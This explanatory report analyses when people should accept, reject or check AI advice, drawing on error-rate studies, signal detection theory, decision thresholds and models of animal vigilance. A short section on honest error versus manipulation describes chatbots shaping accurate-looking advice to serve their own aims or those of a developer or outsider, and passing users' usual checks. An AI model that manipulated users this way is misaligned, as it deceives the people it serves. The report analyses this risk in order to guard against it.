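# How Much Should People Trust and Check AI Advice?

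## Accepting AI advice, checking it, and how each can go wrong

AI advice is any answer, recommendation or analysis from an AI system that a person may act on. People seek it on leases, medicines, tax, computer code and elections, mostly from chatbots. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story. Some of the answers are wrong, and the person asking often cannot tell which. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists therefore study how often people should follow such advice and how much time they should spend checking it first.

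For example, a tenant might want to leave a one-year lease after six months. She thinks a clause in the lease doesn't allow this, but when she pastes the clause into a chatbot and asks, it answers that she can leave. She can accept or reject the answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | She uses the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | She moves out after six months and owes nothing more | She pays for six more months in a flat she could have left |
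| **The answer is wrong** | She moves out and still owes rent to the end of the lease | She stays, as the lease requires, and has lost only the minutes she spent asking |

A wrong answer that a person accepts and uses is an undetected error. In this case she will soon discover it, because the landlord will write to her. If she rejects a right answer, she will get no letter and may never learn that she could have left. The two mistakes can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the question is about the dose of a medicine, using a wrong answer could put someone in hospital, while rejecting a right one might only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist.

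The tenant can also check the chatbot's answer before she decides, by rereading the whole lease, ringing a tenants' advice line or hiring a solicitor. Checking effort is the time, money or other resources a person spends testing one AI output before using it. If the solicitor confirms the chatbot's answer, the check was needless, meaning that the output was already right, although she could not have known that beforehand. Quick checks tend to miss things. Asking the same chatbot again takes almost no effort, but the second answer may repeat the first mistake. A thorough check can take as much effort as not using the AI at all, as it would if she hired a solicitor every time. Checking everything would take most of the time and money the advice saves, so she needs a way to decide what to check.

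### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People usually discuss this choice in terms of "trust", a word that covers several things. Trustworthiness is whether the chatbot deserves to be believed about leases. Trust is the tenant's belief about the chatbot, or her attitude towards it. Reliance is what she does, such as giving notice because of its answer. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, draws the same distinctions but calls reliance "trusting behaviour".

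Everett and colleagues find only loose links between how trustworthy an AI system is, how much people trust it, and how much they rely on it. People form impressions of an AI system from slight cues, much as they do of a stranger, and the impression can be better or worse than the system deserves. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can inspect its workings, as developers have hoped.

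The link from trust to reliance is no stronger. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the risk seems high. Conversely, in a cross-cultural study that the review describes, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A survey showing that the public distrusts AI is therefore weak evidence about how often people follow its advice. Many questionnaires add to the confusion by mixing questions about the person's attitude ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") with questions about the system ("Is ChatGPT reliable?").

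Some philosophers object to saying that people trust AI at all. They argue that genuine trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of commitment, and an AI system has neither, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that, even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The tenant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she has to decide what to do about her lease either way.

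### What counts as too much reliance

When the chatbot and the tenant agree, nobody can tell from her choice whose answer she followed. The reliance level is therefore how often a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. The best level is the one that would give the best average result over many cases of the same kind, with the information available to that person. Over-reliance is a level above that, and under-reliance is a level below it.

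Nobody can follow the rule of accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The tenant would have to know already whether the answer was right, and then she would have had no reason to ask. This is also the problem with a simpler definition, which would count every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance and every rejected right answer as under-reliance. A rule she can follow has to depend on things she can observe or estimate, such as whether the answer fits the wording of the clause, how often chatbots get leases wrong, and how serious a mistake would be. Unless those clues settle the matter completely, any such rule will lead her to accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

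A made-up example shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about leases correctly, a tenant answers 70 correctly on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, with the chatbot right on 27 and the tenant right on 7. If she has nothing else to go on and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does best by always following the chatbot. She will then accept seven wrong answers to questions she would have answered correctly herself. Although each of these will look like gullibility afterwards, she has not over-relied on the chatbot.

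If the chatbot is right only 50 times in 100, they will disagree on 50 questions, and the tenant will be right on 35 of them. Now she does best by keeping to her own reading throughout. Going with the chatbot even some of the time would be over-reliance, including on the occasions when it happened to work out. (A full benchmark, meaning the best result a rational person could reach with the same information, would also have to allow for whatever clues she can pick up in each single case.)

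Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the computing literature tends to treat over-reliance as excessive trust, without measuring it against the best possible use of the AI. Their own experiment produced over-reliance that is hard to dispute. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and only one is honest. They guessed, for money, who the real person was in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own.

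The researchers sorted guesses from the language model GPT-4 to create three advisers, which were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and gave each participant one of them. Picking a contestant at random would be right about 33% of the time. Participants who had the worst adviser and did not know its accuracy did significantly worse than they had alone. When the researchers disclosed its accuracy, participants relied on it less and the loss disappeared. Participants with the best adviser did better than they had alone, and disclosing its accuracy made no difference.

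Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the excess reliance to participants' assumption that the AI was better at the task than it was. The case is artificial, because the researchers had to select GPT-4's failures to create an adviser that did worse than chance. Still, the participants who lost by following it mainly lacked knowledge of how often it was wrong.

### How often AI answers are wrong

The base rate of error is the share of an AI's outputs on a given kind of task that are wrong before anyone checks them. Figures from late 2026 range from a few per cent to more than half, in large part because they are shares of different things.

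Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their makers, asks each model factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software. The model can answer or decline, and the firm publishes a "hallucination rate" for each one. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

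*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

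To turn this into something a user could apply, we also need the share of questions each model answered correctly. Carbon answered 58% correctly and Argon 48%. The share for Opus can be estimated from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The remaining figures follow by arithmetic. The Opus row doesn't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding, and the last column excludes partial answers.

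| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | about 4% |

On these questions, Opus gave more right answers than Carbon but more than three times as many wrong ones. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer Opus, but either of the Google models would probably be safer for someone who will act on an answer without checking it. All of these shares are likely to be higher than in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for current models.

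A study of election questions comes closer to what people ask in practice. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes how researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put popular questions from Google's autocomplete to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics included an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the election questions in the study, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

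Even an average like 13.9% may fit hardly anyone, because results varied by assistant and language. On the voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that results on the ordinary website were comparable, as McQue reported. When the researchers asked about voting in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, error messages or blank, against 14% for the same questions in English.

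Two people who ask the same chatbot about the same election may also get different answers, according to *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu's New York Times article on a research project that Adam Berinsky helps to lead. The researchers said that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. And people do not choose their questions at random. A tenant who understands most of her lease will ask about the one badly drafted clause, where a chatbot may well be least reliable too. The chatbot's error rate on her questions could then be much higher than its average for questions about leases, and no published figure would show it.

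### Honest error and manipulation

Error rates count wrong answers whatever their cause, but they miss bad advice that contains no false statements. Suppose the tenant's chatbot belongs to her letting agency. It might explain the clause correctly but omit a later one that would let her leave sooner. A fact-checker would find no mistake, but the advice would still be manipulation, meaning that it was shaped to serve an aim other than the user's, in a way the user would object to if they saw it.

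Everett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust that roughly match these two risks. Performance trust is confidence that a system works reliably and accurately. Moral trust is confidence that it is ethical and sincere, which people can have or lack whether or not the system has intentions. A system may deserve only one kind, since it can be very capable but deceptive, or well aligned with ethical norms but unreliable.

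An AI's past performance is good evidence of how likely it is to make honest errors. If a chatbot has been right on 200 questions about leases, it will probably be right on the next similar one. The same record is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because whoever shapes the advice loses little by keeping it accurate until a question comes up where misleading people would benefit them. Honest errors also occur wherever the system is weak, regardless of who benefits or how people check, but a manipulator can find out which checks people usually make and shape the advice to pass them.

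When a chatbot manipulates people, it may be serving its own aims or those of its developer, the business that runs it, or an outsider who plants material for it to repeat. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) looked at outsiders and found that, on average, the chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search tools, which were never perfectly neutral either. Separate evidence addresses how often AI systems manipulate people to pursue their own aims.

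If the tenant is worried about an honest mistake, she can compare the chatbot's answer with the clause she asked about, but if she is worried about the letting agency, she has to read the rest of the lease.

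## The case for setting suspicion by error rates and stakes

Honest mistakes are the simpler risk to plan for, because nobody shapes them to look convincing. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide when the evidence is unclear, gives a rule for catching them. A person should check an answer when it looks suspicious enough, and that threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

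Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. People who compare two nearly equal weights sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier, which Fechner attributed to random variation in the sensation itself rather than mere guessing. Psychologists later extended this to other yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence, and medical researchers adopted the methods in the 1970s to assess diagnostic tests. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI and must pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs.

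### Right and wrong answers overlap

A volunteer at a tenants' charity might use a chatbot to draft replies to questions about leases. Some drafts would look odd to her, perhaps because they cite a clause she doesn't recognise. If she scored every draft by how suspicious it looked, wrong drafts would score higher on average, but some of them would look fine and some right drafts would look odd. A graph of the scores would show two overlapping bell curves, one for right drafts and one for wrong ones.

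Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and her impressions don't help her tell wrong drafts from right ones. If d′ is 1, a randomly chosen wrong draft will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one about 76% of the time, and if d′ is 2, about 92%.

Her threshold is the score above which she checks. If d′ is 1 and she sets the threshold midway between the two averages, she will check 69% of the wrong drafts and 31% of the right ones. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also lead to more needless checks, and a higher one would do the reverse. She can reduce both missed errors and needless checks only by getting better at telling right drafts from wrong ones.

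Wixted shows why researchers need to measure how well people tell old items from new ones separately from how readily they say yes. In a made-up memory test, one person recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly says yes to 16% of the new ones, for an overall score of 84% correct. Another person recognises 98% of the old faces but also says yes to half of the new ones, and scores 74%. Both are about equally good at telling old faces from new, with a d′ of about 2. The second person scores lower because they say yes more readily.

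The same confusion can arise with AI. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme was present. Participants who saw an AI's recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say yes. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this change.

### When a check is worth making

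Suppose that checking a draft takes the volunteer 10 minutes and always reveals any mistake. If she sends out a mistake, it takes 210 minutes of letters and phone calls to put right. If she checks, she loses 10 minutes whether or not the draft is wrong. If she doesn't, she loses, on average, 210 minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft is wrong. Checking therefore saves time on average whenever that chance is above 10/210, or about 4.8%.

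The chance depends on how often the chatbot is wrong in general and on how suspicious this draft looks. Bayes' rule combines them. Before she reads the draft, the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate of error. She then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this degree of suspiciousness is among wrong drafts than among right ones. Comparing the result with the break-even odds gives the rule:

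Check when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a needless check / net cost of an undetected error]

The check would have taken 10 minutes and saved her 210, so skipping it lost her a net 200 minutes. The ratio of checking time to net time lost is therefore 1 to 20.

If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the first bracket is 4 and the right-hand side is 4 × 1/20 = 0.2. When d′ is 1, a draft that scores x standard deviations above the average right draft has a likelihood ratio of e^(x − 0.5). Her threshold is then ln(0.2) + 0.5, or −1.11, so she should check even drafts that look somewhat better than the average right one. This threshold is 2.11 standard deviations below the average wrong draft, and only 1.7% of wrong drafts score lower.

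If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, the first bracket is 49 and the right-hand side is 2.45. The threshold rises to 1.40, which is 0.40 standard deviations above the average wrong draft. About 65% of wrong drafts fall below it, so she sends them out unchecked. The table shows the best results she can get per 1,000 drafts at four base rates.

| Base rate of error | Wrong drafts | Drafts she checks | Undetected errors | Total time lost |
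|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 890 | 3.5 | 160 hours |
| 5% | 50 | 346 | 14.5 | 109 hours |
| 2% | 20 | 87 | 13.1 | 60 hours |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 17 hours |

### Why a better AI can leave more errors uncaught

When the chatbot's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, undetected errors rise from about 0.35% of all drafts to 1.3%. The volunteer still loses 100 fewer hours per 1,000 drafts, even though the rise in undetected errors looks like carelessness.

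If she had kept her old threshold after the improvement, she would check about 870 drafts instead of the 87 she checks under the new one, and she would catch about 13 more mistakes. Finding each of those extra mistakes would take about 10 more hours of checking, because almost every draft she looked at would be right, while sending one out would lose her three and a half hours.

In this example, undetected errors peak at about 15 per 1,000 drafts, when the chatbot is wrong roughly 4% of the time. They don't fall below their original level until the chatbot is wrong less than once in about 280 drafts. Anyone who judged the charity by the number of wrong letters it sent would think it had got worse, and they might be right if the 210 minutes covered only the volunteer's time and left out the harm to tenants. Including that harm would lower the right threshold.

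The rise in undetected errors depends partly on how we model checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that a worker cannot tell which drafts are suspicious but can choose how long to search each one. Longer searches find more mistakes, with diminishing returns. The best search time grows with the logarithm of the error rate and is zero below a threshold error rate. In an example where a mistake takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, that threshold is about 0.85%.

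When the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, the share of drafts that go out with a mistake stays at 0.85%, whether the AI is wrong 2% or 30% of the time. As Lijo puts it, "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." If the worker stops searching at the first mistake, that share rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time. This increase is far smaller than the volunteer's, but in both models the worker uses most of the AI's improvement to save time.

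Checking can also stop abruptly. If the volunteer's d′ were 0 and she could only check a draft fully or not at all, she should check every draft when the chatbot is wrong more than 4.8% of the time and none when it is wrong less often. If its error rate fell from 5% to 4.5%, she would stop checking, and undetected errors would rise from 0 to 45 per 1,000 drafts. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes similar jumps in a model where a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to verify the result. According to that paper, the jumps occur because verification takes effort, and they don't depend on the particular formulas.

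### Accept, reject or check

The volunteer could also throw a bad draft away without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when each of the three actions is best. It considers systems that have an easy but unreliable check, such as a score that an AI assigns to its own answer, and a more demanding one that settles the matter, such as inspection by a person.

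Suppose the cheap check gives an accurate probability, w, that the answer is right. Count the cost of one thorough check as 1, and measure other costs in the same unit. If accepting a wrong answer costs a, accepting has an expected cost of a(1 − w). If rejecting a right answer costs b, rejecting has an expected cost of bw. Choosing the cheapest action at each value of w gives two cut-offs:

- reject if w is below 1/b
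- accept if w is above 1 − 1/a
- check thoroughly if w is in between

For example, the tenant from the previous section might save £1,000 by moving early if her lease allows it, and lose £4,000 in rent on an empty flat if it doesn't. A solicitor would settle the question for £200. Then a is 20 and b is 5, so she should reject the chatbot's answer if it is less than 20% likely to be right, accept it if it is more than 95% likely, and otherwise pay the solicitor. She should check even an answer that is 90% likely to be right. If a tenants' advice line could settle the question for £40 worth of her time, the cut-offs would be 4% and 99%, and she should check almost any answer.

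A more expensive check narrows the middle range from both sides. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives the same cut-offs for scholars who must ignore, verify or trust each new paper, and shows when the middle range disappears. If V is the value of using a right answer and D is the damage from using a wrong one, nobody should check once it costs VD/(V + D), which is £800 for the tenant. If the solicitor charged £1,000, the tenant should accept the answer unchecked when it is more than 80% likely to be right and reject it otherwise.

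Kuhle examines what happens when AI makes papers easier to write but checking them takes as long as before. With more papers to get through in the same amount of time, readers stop reading unknown authors and stop checking well-known ones, until an author's reputation alone decides whether anyone uses a paper. Someone who receives ten times as many AI answers as last year, with no more time to check them, is in much the same position.

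Kiyani and colleagues tested a two-threshold method on an AI that solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. When they checked every step thoroughly, the AI solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. With two thresholds, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle. With the quick scores alone, it solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the quick scores were less decisive. There, the two-threshold method reached 60% accuracy with 2 thorough checks per problem, while checking every step reached 63.5% with 2.8.

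### How to use the AI's confidence

Many AI systems can give a confidence figure with each answer. If the volunteer knows that these figures match how often the drafts are right, she can use an error rate of 2% as the base rate for drafts marked "98% confident" and 20% for those marked "80% confident". As the table of base rates shows, she should then check about nine-tenths of the 80% drafts and less than a tenth of the 98% drafts. This assumes that her own impression adds information to the chatbot's figure. If both depend on the same thing, such as how standard the clause is, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

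An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 90% of the answers marked "90%" are correct. But confidence can be calibrated without being useful. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could mark every answer "80%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the volunteer couldn't use those figures to choose which drafts to check.

She needs right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and this can happen without calibration. A chatbot might mark all its right answers "99%" and all its wrong ones "97%". It would be far too confident in its mistakes, but a volunteer who had seen enough of its answers could catch every one by checking whatever was marked below 98%. The tenant asks only once, so she has no way to learn this. Given a wrong answer marked 97%, she would take the number at face value and move out, because it is above her 95% cut-off.

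Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study how this ability to rank answers combines with an AI's overall accuracy. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. They then calculate the switch point, which is the stated confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person. The person should keep their own answer below that point and take the AI's above it. With confidence expressed as log-odds, the formula is:

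Switch point = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + [σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)] × [log-odds of the person's accuracy − log-odds of the AI's accuracy]

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, and σ is the spread around each average. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the switch point is midway between the two averages. A more accurate AI has a lower switch point, so the person should follow it at lower confidence. This adjustment matters less when the AI's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

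Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, each of whom had one of five AI assistants for 100 rounds. In each round, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and named the most common colour. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and finally learned the correct one. Before the advice, they were right about 55% of the time. The last column of the table applies the researchers' formula for final accuracy to a person who is right 55% of the time alone.

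| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence ranks answers | Participants' accuracy after advice | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three assistants that were right 66% of the time, because its confidence showed when to ignore it. Participants came fairly close to the formula's figures, but they had 100 rounds of immediate feedback to learn what the confidence scores meant, and few chatbot users get comparable feedback. Confidence scores also matter less to people who know little about the subject. Someone who can only guess should follow the AI regardless of its confidence, so the most accurate AI is best for them.

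### Why most checks should turn out to be needless

When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the best threshold produces many false alarms. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, fever and anxiety, so often seem excessive.

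Nesse gives the example of a noise that might come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms and that this is normal. The 99% applies only to noises right at the threshold, since louder noises more often come from lions, but false alarms can still be the large majority.

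Most of the volunteer's checks are also needless. The share is 78% when the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and 92% when it is wrong 2% of the time. She is already checking as little as she should, though after a month of confirming correct drafts she might think she was wasting her time.

Error management theory, which psychologists developed to explain apparent errors in human judgement, applies similar reasoning to evolution. If organisms can't avoid errors, natural selection should favour those that lean towards the less harmful kind. Orrock, Sih and colleagues (2015) apply the theory to plants in *Error management in plant allocation to herbivore defense*. They use a threshold that, like the volunteer's, depends on the odds of an attack and the payoffs of the possible outcomes. Light grazing can kill a seedling, so they expect seedlings to build up defences at faint signs of danger,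 such as chemicals from a wounded neighbour. A mature tree can survive some damage and should need stronger signs. By the same reasoning, a person could reasonably check a chatbot's answer about the dose of a medicine but accept its answer about a film, even if it is equally reliable on both subjects.

This argument supports cautious action without requiring pessimism about the AI. The tenant can think an answer is 90% likely to be right and still pay the solicitor. Lijo adds a reason to lean towards assuming a higher error rate when the rate is uncertain. In the example with the 5-minute average search, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per draft, including the time lost to missed mistakes, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7.

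This argument is weaker, however, when the check misses mistakes. If the volunteer's check caught only half of them, it would be worth making only when the chance of a mistake was above 9.5%, twice the earlier figure. Leaning towards suspicion is also a poor policy for someone who has no better alternative to the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who choose between their own answer and an AI's, finds that a general tendency to accept the AI's answer improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

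### Three assumptions

The rule treats each decision separately, assuming that a check takes the same ten minutes however many the volunteer has already made, and that one mistake does not change how much harm the next would do. Biologists have questioned this assumption in their own models. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, on animals that respond to other species' alarms, starts from the standard model with fixed payoffs and then considers animals whose energy reserves run down as they flee. An animal that fled from every faint noise would starve. In some models of repeated danger, more danger even justifies less caution.

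The second assumption is that the person knows the base rate of error. The tenant does not, and published averages may not fit her question. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%. A person who accepts answers without checking also stops learning how often the answers are wrong. For this reason, Kiyani and colleagues' method checks a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject outright.

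Following the rule exactly can still lead to bad decisions if the person is wrong about the error rate. Lijo had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review financial briefs containing nine figures each, with instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When given the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes and, at a 3% error rate, save only 18 on average, so the reviewer's decision followed from the rate it was given. Adding a warning to treat that rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. This was one AI model following explicit time values, so it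 is not evidence about how people behave.

The last assumption is that the base rate stays fixed whatever the person does. It fails when manipulators adapt to people's checks, but it can also fail when all the errors are unintentional. An AI's developer may update it without notice, or the volunteer may start sending it harder questions as she comes to trust it. New mistakes can also look different from old ones. Orrock and colleagues suggest that a plant may fail to defend itself against a newly arrived herbivore because the signs resemble those of a harmless native one. Similarly, a volunteer who has learned to spot invented clauses may miss an answer that quotes a real but outdated law.

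## The case for checking as animals watch for predators

The charity volunteer's check took ten minutes and found every mistake, so she only had to decide which drafts to check. Most real checks are more like those in Lijo's model, where the worker also chooses how long to search.

Since the 1970s, biologists have studied how animals divide their time between feeding and watching for predators. A bird that looks up from feeding is more likely to see a hawk in time, but it can't eat while it watches. The biologists' models predict how much time an animal should spend watching, and the same mathematics gives a rule for how long to spend checking an AI's answer.

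### From flocks to Brown's formula

Biologists call this watching vigilance. Pulliam (1973), in *On the advantages of flocking*, produced the first explicit model of it, in which animals alternate between feeding and brief looks around. In such models, a predator succeeds if no animal looks up during its final approach. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026), in *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, write the chance of spotting the predator as 1 − e^(−Sτ), where S is the whole flock's looks per minute and τ is the length of the approach in minutes. If a hawk's approach takes 10 seconds and each bird looks up three times a minute at random, a lone bird spots the hawk 39% of the time and a flock of four spots it 86% of the time.

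Pulliam's model left out food, as Beauchamp and Ruxton (2015), in *Modeling scan and interscan durations in antipredator vigilance*, point out. In 1982 Pulliam, Pyke and Caraco, in *The scanning behavior of juncos*, added the fact that a bird that looks up more often eats more slowly. Brown (1999), in *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection*, then combined watching with a second way to stay safe, which is to leave a dangerous feeding place early, while it still has food in it. Brown's model gives the risk of death while feeding as:

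μ = m / (k + bu)

- μ is the rate at which predators kill animals in this situation
- m is how often the animal encounters a predator
- u is the share of its time that it spends watching, from 0 to 1
- k is how survivable an encounter is without any watching, so that the chance of death is then 1/k
- b is how effective watching is at reducing that chance

Suppose k is 2 and b is 8. An animal that never looks up dies in half of its encounters. One that watches half the time dies in one encounter in six, and one that watches all the time dies in one in ten. The first half of an animal's attention therefore adds much more safety than the second.

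The animal should watch more until the safety it gains from a little more watching is worth only as much as the food it loses. The best level of vigilance is then:

u* = √[mF / (f · b · ∂F/∂e)] − k/b

Here f is the rate at which the animal would gather food if it never looked up. F is its fitness if it survives, which is roughly the number of offspring it can still expect. The derivative ∂F/∂e is how much one more unit of food energy would add to that fitness, which is larger when the animal is hungrier. If the formula gives a negative number, the animal shouldn't watch at all.

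According to the formula, an animal should watch more when predators are common or when it has more to lose by dying, and less when it is hungry. The effect of b is less obvious, because b appears twice. If watching hardly helps, the animal might as well eat. If watching works very well, a little is enough. Vigilance should therefore be highest when watching is moderately effective. (Brown's own summary mentions only the rise.)

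### Tests on ibex, gerbils and mountain goats

Iribarren and Kotler (2012), in *Patch use and vigilance behaviour by Nubian ibex*, tested the model on free-ranging wild goats in Israel's Negev Desert. They put trays of food near a cliff, where ibex are safe, and farther away. They also blocked the view between some trays and the cliff, and gave the animals extra food in some trials. They watched the ibex and measured how much food was left in the trays, since an animal that feels unsafe stops eating sooner.

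The ibex left more food when they were far from the cliff, when obstructions blocked the view and when they had extra food. In these conditions they were also more vigilant or more "apprehensive", meaning they paid less attention to feeding because they were alert to danger. The formula predicts the results for distance and extra food. The result for blocked views also fits if watching was already quite effective, because the ibex would then need to watch more when obstructions made watching less effective.

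Gerbils did the opposite, watching less when their view was blocked. Embar, Kotler and Mukherjee (2011), in *Risk management in optimal foragers*, put obstructions around feeding trays in a large enclosure and exposed the gerbils to barn owls or foxes. When a predator was present, the gerbils with blocked views also ate less and spent less time at the riskiest trays. They seem to have given up on watching and used Brown's other method, which is to leave.

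Both results fit the prediction that vigilance rises and then falls as watching becomes more effective, which makes the prediction hard to refute. A researcher would need to know beforehand how effective an animal's watching was to say whether its vigilance should rise or fall. The obstructions may also have given predators places to hide, which would make the trays more dangerous as well as harder to watch from. In a computer simulation by Beauchamp and Ruxton, the best length for a single look rose and then fell as predators became easier to spot, but the total time spent looking generally kept rising.

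*Linking proximate drivers and fitness returns of vigilance in a large ungulate* (2024) poses a harder problem for these models. It used 12 years of observations of individually marked female mountain goats in the wild. The females watched more in forest than in the open, and more when they had young. But the researchers found no evidence that vigilant females, or their offspring, survived better.

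One possible reason is that a goat that watches more eats less. If most goats were already close to their best level, watching somewhat more or less would make little difference to survival. Beauchamp and Ruxton suspected a similar plateau in their simulation, because repeated runs gave quite different best answers. The researchers who studied the goats suggest another reason, that a goat's vigilance may change too much between occasions to be a stable trait.

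### How long to check an AI's answer

Brown's model is about animals, and the translation to AI advice is this report's own. Suppose that a bookkeeper has a chatbot prepare expense summaries for clients. His time is worth $1 a minute, and a mistake that reaches a client costs him $400. If he spends s minutes checking a summary, his expected cost is:

pL / (1 + αs) + cs

The base rate of error, p, takes the place of encounters with predators. L is the loss from an undetected error, and c is the cost of a minute's checking. The effectiveness of checking is α, and 1/α is the number of minutes a person needs to find half of the mistakes. If α is 0.5, they will find half in 2 minutes, three-quarters in 6 and nine-tenths in 18.

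He should stop when another minute would prevent less than $1 of expected loss. That point is:

s* = √[pL / (cα)] − 1/α

The table shows what this means for the bookkeeper when α is 0.5.

| Base rate of error | Minutes of checking per summary | Share of mistakes he finds | Undetected errors per 1,000 summaries | Expected cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 78% | 22 | $15.89 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 68% | 16 | $10.65 |
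| 2.5% | 2.5 | 55% | 11 | $6.94 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 29% | 7 | $3.66 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 | $2.00 |

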